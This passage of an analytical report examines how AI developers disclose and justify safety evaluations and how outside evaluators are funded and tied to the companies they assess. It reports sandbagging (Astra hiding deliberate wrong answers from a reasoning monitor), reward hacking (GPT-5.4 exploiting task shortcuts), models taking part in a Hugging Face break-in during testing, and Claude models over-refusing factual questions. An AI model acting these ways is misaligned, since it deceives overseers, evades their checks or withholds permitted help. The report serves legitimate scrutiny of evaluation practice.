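None of the 20 evaluation reports stated when its findings would expire. An evaluator could warn readers that a particular kind of change, such as Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology safeguards, would make its results unreliable.

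Staufer and colleagues scored how thoroughly developers reported their evaluations, not how good the evaluations were. A report that said there had been no outside review and justified its absence would receive full marks for that item. The sample was also small and predates the most recent arrangements between developers and evaluators.

### Where the reviews agree and disagree

Eight companies appear in both the transparency index and the more recent safety index. The table compares their transparency index points for disclosing risk evaluations with three of their safety index grades.

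| Company | Wan and colleagues, 2025: risk points out of 5 | Future of Life Institute, 2026: risk assessment | Same review: information sharing | Same review: safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | C+ | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 3 | C+ | B- | C+ |
| Google | 1 | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | 1 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| DeepSeek | 1 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba | 0 | F | D | D- |
| xAI | 0 | D- | D | D |
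| Mistral | 0 | F | D- | F |

In all the reviews, Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more about risk than most of their competitors. Google's results vary most, from one point out of five in 2025 to a shared top grade for risk assessment in 2026. The 2025 review covered Gemini 2.5 and required specific disclosures. The 2026 review gave credit for practices such as outside testing and rewards for finding flaws, and drew on Google's survey answers. Google may have improved, but the different criteria could also explain the change.

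The two indexes do not cover all the same companies. IBM was the most open developer in the transparency index, scoring 95 out of 100 compared with Anthropic's 46, but it does not appear in the safety index. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for the safety index mainly for the capability of their models, and IBM's models are not among those that cause the most concern. IBM estimated that one of its Granite models had cost only about $10 million to build, and it sells to businesses that want assurances about the models they buy.

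Anthropic ranks first on safety frameworks in both the SaferAI review and the safety index, but the two rankings are not independent because the index used SaferAI's framework indicators and evidence, although its own panel did the grading. The scores, 34 percent in one review and a B- in the other, are hard to interpret without their grading scales. They differ despite the shared material, partly because the framework had changed and partly because the reviewers graded differently.

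The average score on the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes this as an overall dip but notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original indicators. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and many of the others became stricter. The sample of companies also changed, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before.

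These changes make the 17-point fall a poor measure of how much companies stopped disclosing. Mistral supplied a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and lost 37 points. But Anthropic also stopped supplying one and lost only five, while Meta still took part and lost 29. Companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

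In the safety index, four of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition received a lower overall grade, and only Meta improved. The reviewers especially criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) presents this as a sign that the industry's voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Several of the same companies had meanwhile published fuller frameworks, so a company can disclose more about its policy while committing to less.

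### Companies' objections and the limits of the scores

Of the companies that refused to take part, one told Wan and colleagues that it did not consider itself an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that serve businesses, and a third that its team was too busy. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the results, since the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses.

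The complaint about workload is stronger, because companies that put more effort into the process score better. During the response stage, companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 19 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of nearly ten points. A small developer without staff to spare for this work could look more secretive than it is.

Anthropic and Google also said that disclosure would harm security when they withheld information on certain indicators, but both published enough about their protections against model theft to earn the point for that subject. Wan and colleagues concluded that a company can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. The security argument is stronger for withholding detailed instructions on testing dangerous abilities.

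Scores are also harder to compare across countries, because Chinese developers may report to their government through channels that Western reviewers do not see. The Future of Life Institute gave its panel a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, and Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker search for documents. These measures help reviewers interpret public information but do not show what companies tell officials privately.

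Reviewers can also miss public information. The AI agent found material that Wan and colleagues' own searches had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. The team added the relevant findings before scoring, but reviews that rely on human searches alone could miss similar material.

The scorers have their own interests and opinions. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and its panel includes the head of Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. One of the institute's indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled, which measures the company's policy position more than its openness. SaferAI rates companies against a standard that its own staff helped develop. Rishi Bommasani, a leader of the transparency index, helped write the European Union's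 code of practice for AI developers. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google after the team had settled the scores, according to the paper.

None of this proves that the scores are biased, and readers can check many of them. SaferAI and the transparency index publish reasons for individual scores, so readers can reject a criterion and keep the rest. The safety index is harder to check because readers see the evidence and the average grades but not how each expert reached a decision.

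Checking the scoring does not establish whether the companies' statements are true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify them independently and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also cannot always tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. Its reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and work with outside testers, yet OpenAI's models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. A company can accurately describe extensive testing and still fail to contain the model it is testing.

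## Whether published test results support the safety claims

A developer can report a test accurately and still draw a conclusion that the result does not support. To support a safety claim with a test score, the developer has to explain how the test relates to a real danger and what score would indicate that danger. In 2025, critics said the leading companies mostly left this explanation out of their reports, especially for biological and cyber risks.

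### A verdict on biological risk from 2025

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* came out in April 2025. It covers two models that the company placed below the "High" threshold of its safety framework. In biology, a model would cross that threshold if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of doing so. It ran four biology tests:

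- Long written questions covered five stages of making and using a biological weapon. Helpful-only versions of both models scored above 20 percent at every stage, and OpenAI noted that the test was "reaching saturation", which means it would soon stop distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones.
- A set of 350 unpublished questions covered problems in virology experiments. Both models beat the average human score of 40 percent, but so did every other model OpenAI tested, including the older GPT-4o.
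- ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions, asked how to fix errors in laboratory procedures. All the models fell short of the 54 percent that OpenAI called the experts' consensus score. All but one version of o3 also fell short of the median expert's 42 percent.
- Questions on tacit knowledge covered things that people usually learn only by doing the work. Both models beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63 percent, but not the experts' consensus score of 80 percent.

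OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that neither model reached High. The card does not explain how the group reached that decision from these scores. OpenAI gave no score that would have counted as High, no rule for combining four tests with conflicting results, and no estimate of how much a model that answers written questions well would help a novice in a laboratory. Beating the average human in virology was apparently not enough, since GPT-4o had already done so without qualifying as High, and readers can't tell what that test contributed to the decision.

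The verdict may still have been right, but readers had to work out the argument for it themselves. The ProtocolQA results were some evidence that the models lacked practical skill, and a novice needs more than written advice to work with dangerous organisms.

Some of the card's cybersecurity results are easier to interpret. OpenAI asked the models to break into two simulated networks, and neither model broke into either network without being given part of the solution. Repeated failure at a whole task is fairly direct evidence that a model could not do it under those conditions. But OpenAI also wrote that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. The card does not define sufficient success, and o3 solved 59 percent of those challenges when it had 12 attempts at each.

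### The same reading of a 2026 card

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It treated the model as High in biology but not as Critical, the next level up. This time OpenAI explained why it chose its tests for the High threshold. It believes that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. It also gave each test a numerical "indicative threshold" taken from the performance of human experts.

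| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as successes, which is deliberately cautious because Astra might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly. On tacit knowledge, Astra scores above the threshold if refusals count as successes and below it if they count as failures, and the two scores differ by 16 of the 60 questions. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds on the cautious count, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

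Readers can follow most of this reasoning, dispute particular steps, and use it to reconsider the 2025 decision. The thresholds for ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge, 54 and 80 percent, are the same figures the earlier card gave as consensus scores, and o3 and o4-mini fell short of both. OpenAI's decision might therefore have been the same under the later thresholds, although nobody outside the company could have known this at the time. OpenAI called the 54 percent a consensus score in 2025 but the 80th-percentile expert's score in 2026, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

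Three passes out of four were enough for High, but OpenAI did not say whether two would have been. It also wrote that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might change its conclusion, but did not say what results would.

The decision that Astra is not Critical has weaker support. A model reaches that level in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. Astra fell below OpenAI's threshold on all four current tests. It came closest on a test from Dyno, which also supplied Anthropic's RNA task. Astra had to predict how well variants of a virus's protein shell would package, and scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On another test, which involved predicting how mutations affect a human protein, it scored 0.40 against 0.60.

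OpenAI called these thresholds preliminary. For three of the tests, it drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting a threshold was difficult. It did not say whether it set the thresholds before seeing Astra's scores. A developer that sets a threshold afterwards can place it just above the model's score. Most of Astra's scores are far enough from the thresholds that a small adjustment would not matter, but the Dyno result is closer.

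The tests also cover only part of the definition. All four measure skills related to biological design, so poor results are good evidence that Astra could not complete the whole process alone. They are weaker evidence that it could not help an expert, who might already have design software and need help with something else. SecureBio tested versions of Astra before release and found that it was the first model in its tests to generate designable proteins within the limits of the task. The card includes this finding without explaining how it affected the verdict.

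Low scores are reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes telling Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by Astra's predecessor. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it underperformed on the biology tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

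Faults in a test can also distort a score. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some interim versions of Astra had inferred, from the name of a software setting, that each question had a single right answer among five candidates. Astra itself scored zero on this test, and OpenAI did not explain why. If one correct pick earned credit, random guessing would have scored about 20 percent, so the zero probably reflects something other than a lack of biological skill.

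Developers can also justify a verdict by comparing a new model with an older one. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as having very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own). This saves repeating the whole argument, but any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the new one. In September, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as low rather than very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. If that uncertainty also applies to Fable 5, the July argument for Opus 5 is weaker too.

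### What an outsider needs to check a claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators report the claim they are testing, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods, and their checks for misleading results. A developer that uses a test to justify a release should also disclose what it compared the score with, the threshold it set in advance, and what result would have changed its decision. The table applies these requirements to the two OpenAI cards, mainly to their biology tests.

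| What an outsider needs | o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release candidates and helpful-only versions | Astra, plus a helpful-only version for most tests of the Critical threshold |
| Safeguards on or off | Stated for some tests | Scores with and without an adjustment for refusals |
| Elicitation effort | Methods named in general terms | Tools described for most Critical tests, other methods in general terms |
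| Number of attempts | Varies by test | Stated for some cyber tests but not in the descriptions of the biology tests |
| Baseline | Human scores for three of four tests | Human experts for the High tests, mostly expert judgment for the Critical tests |
| Threshold set in advance | No numbers | Numbers for every test, but no dates |
| Result that would change the decision | None given | Laboratory studies might, but no result specified |

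These details can change a score considerably. OpenAI's playbook cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the best score was only a lower limit on what the model could do.

Whether a test result supports a safety claim depends partly on how many attempts the model was allowed. A model that solves a task 10 percent of the time will solve it at least once in 12 independent attempts about 72 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). The 72 percent figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying and recognize success. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI reported the rate of success within 12 attempts for hacking challenges,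 but often the rate on a single attempt for tests of AI self-improvement. For multiple-choice biology questions, it reported results based on the model's most common answer over 32 attempts. When Google DeepMind recalculated its score on a test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

Evaluators also have to check how a model got its score. OpenAI's playbook describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tasks, and removing those successes cut the estimate to about six hours. In the Astra card, OpenAI warned that a perfect score on one hacking test might be inflated because the model had seen old software flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given,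 but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled.

The same answers can produce different scores depending on how refusals are counted. SecureBio excludes refused questions, whereas OpenAI's adjustment counts them as successes. SecureBio's method would give about 60 percent when applied to OpenAI's virology results for Astra, between the 55.8 and 63.1 percent in OpenAI's card. SecureBio also cautions that its human experts often answered only some of the questions, so comparisons between a model and those experts may depend on which questions the experts received.

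### How selective reporting can make a model look safer

A developer can meet most of these requirements for the result it publishes and still mislead readers by leaving out others. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a developer measures how often attackers can make a model break its safety rules. It takes ten independent measurements, which vary by chance around a true rate of 20 percent. They follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of ten such measurements will, on average, be about 1.54 standard deviations below the true rate:

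20 − (1.54 × 3) ≈ 15.4 percent

If the developer publishes only the lowest measurement, the reported rate will be nearly a quarter lower on average, although the model is no safer.

Repeating a measurement can change whether a model passes. Suppose the developer has promised to release the model only if the rate is below 17 percent, and a single measurement has about a 16 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of ten measurements passes is then 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82 percent.

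This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A team might treat its worst results as faulty and repeat only those, or adjust the test several times and keep the final version. If the ten results came from ten versions of the model, the version with the lowest score might really be safer, but its score would probably still make it look safer than it is. A fresh test of that version would correct most of this error. Readers could also judge the result if the developer published all ten measurements, or at least their number, average and spread. In the example, the average of all ten would usually fall within about one point of the true rate.

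Selecting an extreme result can also be a reasonable precaution. When OpenAI had two Astra scores on the human protein test, one from a helpful-only version, it put the higher one in its table, which makes the model look more capable and therefore more dangerous. In some tests of resistance to attack, OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt in a series. Neither OpenAI card contains evidence that the company published only its most flattering runs, but readers can't rule this out when they don't know how many times a test was run. The same problem arises when a developer omits whole tests.

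### Late and missing system cards

None of this checking is possible until a system card exists, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that this appeared to violate several voluntary commitments, including a 2023 promise at the White House to publish reports that included safety evaluations for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. On April 2, a Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

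In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, Google promised a detailed technical report once the model family became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The company called the model a preview, and Gülen (2025) explained in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

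The preview label is a weak reason for delay, because the public could already use the model and Google was offering it widely to American college students. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the six-page card "meager" and suggested that Google might not have finished testing before release, or might have finished and decided to withhold the results until the full launch. Outsiders could not tell whether this was a failure of safety practice, as in the first case, or of transparency, as in the second.

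OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1, released on April 14, 2025. AllSides (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan explain that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. A weaker model may add little risk if the company has already tested a stronger one thoroughly, but OpenAI did not release o3 and o4-mini, or their system card, until two days later. It also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so the older model's safety results could not establish that GPT-4.1 added little risk. A model that is weaker overall can still be better at a particular dangerous task or easier to misuse.

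OpenAI later responded to some of these concerns when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. It launched a public Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal test results more often, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's head of safety systems maintained that the model raised different safety considerations from a frontier model. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, a web research tool, weeks after releasing the tool, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its card until August.

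In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version that uses more computing power, on the same day, but published a system card only for the first. Mahajan and a co-author argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) that Pro was probably the best available model for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. They had noticed the problem after mistakenly running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper version, at a cost of $6,000. The model did unexpectedly well, and they could find no safety card to compare the result with.

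They corrected their post after a reader pointed out that OpenAI had explained this practice before. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes the Pro version as the same underlying model with a setting that lets it pursue several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI therefore treated the standard model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. This is reasonable for traits that extra computation barely affects, but it may affect dangerous abilities more. OpenAI tested GPT-5 Pro separately in biology because the extra computation could raise scores and the standard model was already near the High threshold.

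Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, but said outsiders should test such versions when developers publish no results. That spring, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card again used the standard model's results as proxies for the Pro version's, but also included separate evaluations of Pro in certain areas. This partly answers the criticism, since readers can see at least some effects of the extra computing power.

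Cards published on time may still need correcting. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in its first month. It replaced scores on a health test after finding that it had set the test up incorrectly, and it removed a chart from the section on how the model reasons about being graded. It also added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. OpenAI listed these changes with their dates at the top of the card.

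### Models used only inside the company

Employees may use a model for some time before its developer publishes a system card. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It later said that details of its safety tests would appear in the system card "at launch". In the September card, OpenAI disclosed that it had at first restricted Astra's use inside the company, then made it more widely available to employees as a coding agent. OpenAI had also paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards.

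Outsiders therefore got the detailed results only after the period of internal use that those safeguards were meant to cover. OpenAI's stated plan tied publication to Astra's launch, so the plan would not have called for publishing the results if OpenAI had decided never to release the model. This creates an awkward incentive, because a developer that keeps its most dangerous model to itself may have to disclose less about it than about a safer model that it sells.

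Keeping a model inside the company removes the risk of misuse by the public, but someone could still steal the model, or it could take harmful actions with the access that employees give it. OpenAI took precautions against both by encrypting stored copies of Astra, monitoring the model's actions and reasoning whenever it used tools, and requiring it to pass alignment tests before internal use. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a document published at release would have come too late to warn anyone about it.

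Developers have reasons not to publish a full system card for every internal model. They train many experimental versions, and detailed results could help competitors or thieves identify which ones are worth copying. Short notices like OpenAI's August announcement avoid much of this problem, but outsiders can't check the claim because the notices omit scores and test conditions. Developers can also publish periodic reports, which need not wait for a launch. In its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic explained its increased uncertainty about alignment risk before the Fable 5.1 card appeared.

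Missing reports on internal models are also harder to notice. Journalists could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available and ask Google where its model card was. But outsiders may not know about a model that only employees use unless the developer announces it or an insider reveals it.

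## Who runs the evaluations and who pays for them

Developers run most of the evaluations in their system cards themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 public cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. A small group of outside organizations ran the other 166 or so, and many of these organizations appear in several developers' cards. Developers sometimes fund the outside organizations that help evaluate their models.

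### How concentrated the funding is

A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds outside evaluation, and the study found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. A test of this kind compares the actual pattern of funding with patterns in which grants are matched to funders at random. For example, if 100 grants were randomly divided among ten funders, each funder would make about ten, and it would be very unlikely for one to make 35.

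Because donors specialize, however, funding in a small, new field would probably be more concentrated than chance would predict even if no donor had ever tried to influence a result. Concentration matters mainly because evaluators who share a donor may also share its priorities, and may all lose funding at once if the donor changes its mind.

The best-known philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the philanthropic organization of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A newsletter article, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, estimates that the two have directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding. The estimate covers far more than evaluations, so their share of evaluation funding could be quite different. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX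 in November 2022 ended about $32 million a year in grants and made the field more dependent on its remaining donors. Coefficient Giving has itself argued that AI safety needs more funders.

Donors also pay for tests that other people run. Open Philanthropy funded several benchmarks that the British and American government institutes later used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These included LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Cybench, which covers hacking. Listing only who ran each test would make these look like purely government evaluations, even though whoever designs a test decides which danger it measures and what counts as success. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a study from Oxford, notes that the line between developing and conducting an evaluation is sometimes blurred.

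The funding map can include only what evaluators and funders disclose, so a developer may have paid an evaluator even where the map shows no payment. Unlisted payments from developers would make evaluators look more independent than they are, and unlisted small donors would make funding look more concentrated than it is. Even a disclosed grant is hard to interpret without the evaluator's total income, since the same sum could be 2 percent of one organization's budget and half of another's.

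The research organization Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it and had access to much of it, but Epoch did not disclose this until December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch later said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. FrontierMath measures ability, not danger, but if a developer's ties to a safety test were kept secret in the same way, readers could not consider them when judging the results. In *Our funding*, Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

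### Accenture, a paid evaluator and business partner

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as the lead. Faculty's staff will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment, and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, an average of at least $200 million a year. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

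Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. It acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also said the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which was available yet.

Accenture may have a larger interest in the outcome than its fee. In December 2025, the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other businesses adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. An alarming evaluation could therefore frighten off Accenture's own customers. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. US law restricts business ties of this kind between public companies and their auditors.

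On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organizations that evaluate AI, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators that are not owned or governed by developers and have no "other significant commercial business" with them. Accenture's partnership is hard to reconcile with that condition. The condition also favors the Forum's members over large consultancies that might compete for the same work, though this doesn't make it a bad rule. The signatories would still let developers pay for evaluations, as long as payment and rewards don't depend on the findings.

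One argument for choosing Accenture is that it is a large firm with many other clients, so losing Anthropic's fee would hurt it less than it would hurt a small laboratory. It also has experience with how companies use AI in practice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet that definition and still profit when Claude sells well. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Accenture's shares rose 7 percent in extended trading, so investors seem to have welcomed the arrangement.

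### METR, which takes no fee but needs access

METR does not accept payment from developers for its assessments. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which prevents people with a personal stake in a developer from funding its evaluator.

METR does accept free use of developers' models. When it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI credits, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of the $71 million in commitments, so METR could probably have paid for the credits itself. But OpenAI also provided things that METR couldn't have bought elsewhere, including more than a thousand internal transcripts and unusually high limits on how fast it could run the models.

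METR explained in a footnote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

METR's footnote is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator's concern about future access affected a report. It doesn't show that any finding was wrong, and a less candid organization would have left it out. But readers can't tell which passages would have been different without that concern. Unlike a paid auditor, METR has no fees to lose, but it wants developers to keep inviting it back, and donations can't remove that pressure.

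Closer cooperation may increase evaluators' dependence on the companies they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices in October 2026 and gave them company equipment and workspace. Anthropic says it aims to let evaluators understand its systems about as well as it does. However, its own definition of independence excludes operational dependence, and a team that works on the company's computers in the company's offices depends on it for nearly every practical need.

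Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR had too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. The second objection is strong if METR is supposed to act like a bank supervisor, the comparison Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The objection matters less if METR's task is only to find out what is happening and report it, although Anthropic could still end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to other organizations, so it will not rely on METR alone.

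### Philanthropy and investments

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't have to please a client, but the donations may not last. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the task, and argues for pooled funding from developers. Donors have also paid for tests that regulators need. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force testing whether AI models manipulate people. The tests were for the European Union's AI Office, which needed the results before its enforcement powers took effect. Another grant supported similar work by the research group FAR.AI. The AI Office therefore relied on private donors' funding decisions for evidence it might otherwise have lacked.

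Some donors also have money in AI companies. In the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman mapped the ties among AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks readers how they would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

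The comparison makes the appearance of a conflict vivid, but a map of connections can show only that influence is possible. A donor who funds a charity that funds a laboratory has much less control over a test than a developer that picks the laboratory and can refuse to hire it again. Bak-Coleman describes the map as incomplete and gives no example of a donor changing a result. Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions because the public has to trust it. That is a reasonable argument for disclosing donors' holdings, even if the effect on evaluations is unknown.

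Evaluators can have a financial stake in the AI industry. Epoch AI holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, which gives it little reason to favor one developer over another, but it gains if the industry as a whole prospers. It also sells research to companies and tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. This keeps it from subsidizing those companies and helps pay for its public work.

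### When competitors do the testing

Developers can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

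Each company published unflattering findings about the other. A competitor has the skills and computing power to evaluate a rival's models, and doesn't need a fee. But a company that publishes a harsh report can expect one in return, and both benefit if the public believes that leading developers are careful. The models were also already on the market, so the results came too late to affect the decisions to release them.

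Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some people thought this unlikely because the companies competed so fiercely. To have a model tested before release, a developer would have to show it to a rival.

A competitor can also have a stake in an outside evaluator. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) uses this case to criticize AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. The standard prohibits organizational or financial control by the company under evaluation, but does not expressly prohibit control by its competitors.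 If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the work to go ahead. The public announcements do not indicate that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but an evaluator funded by a client's rival could have a reason to be too harsh, and rules against flattering the client would not address that.

Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations for writing medical guidelines. Under those rules, panelists with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

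### Family, friends and former colleagues

People who know how to test frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them, and many know each other socially. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

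METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. It did not say when OpenAI first approached him, which a fuller answer would include.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant in the same position would probably have to withdraw from the audit, and that one who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict of interest.

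AI companies and safety officials argue that the research community has always been small and that developers' former staff are well suited to judge what models can do. This is a good reason to use them as evaluators but a weaker reason not to disclose their ties to developers, because disclosure does not prevent anyone from working.

Bak-Coleman found several ties that the AEF-1 checklist misses. One question on the checklist is whether any evaluator currently works for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. In an assessment of Anthropic published in November 2026, METR could truthfully answer "No" although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but its answer on the checklist would have been the same if it had not.

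Two other cases involve past work. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the GPT-4o system card later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o by the nonprofit Transluce. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI's models, but the report's checklist does not list this former job. The journal *PNAS* considers competing interests relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. A similar rule for AI evaluations would require disclosures for many people, because staff move often, but each disclosure would need only a line of text.

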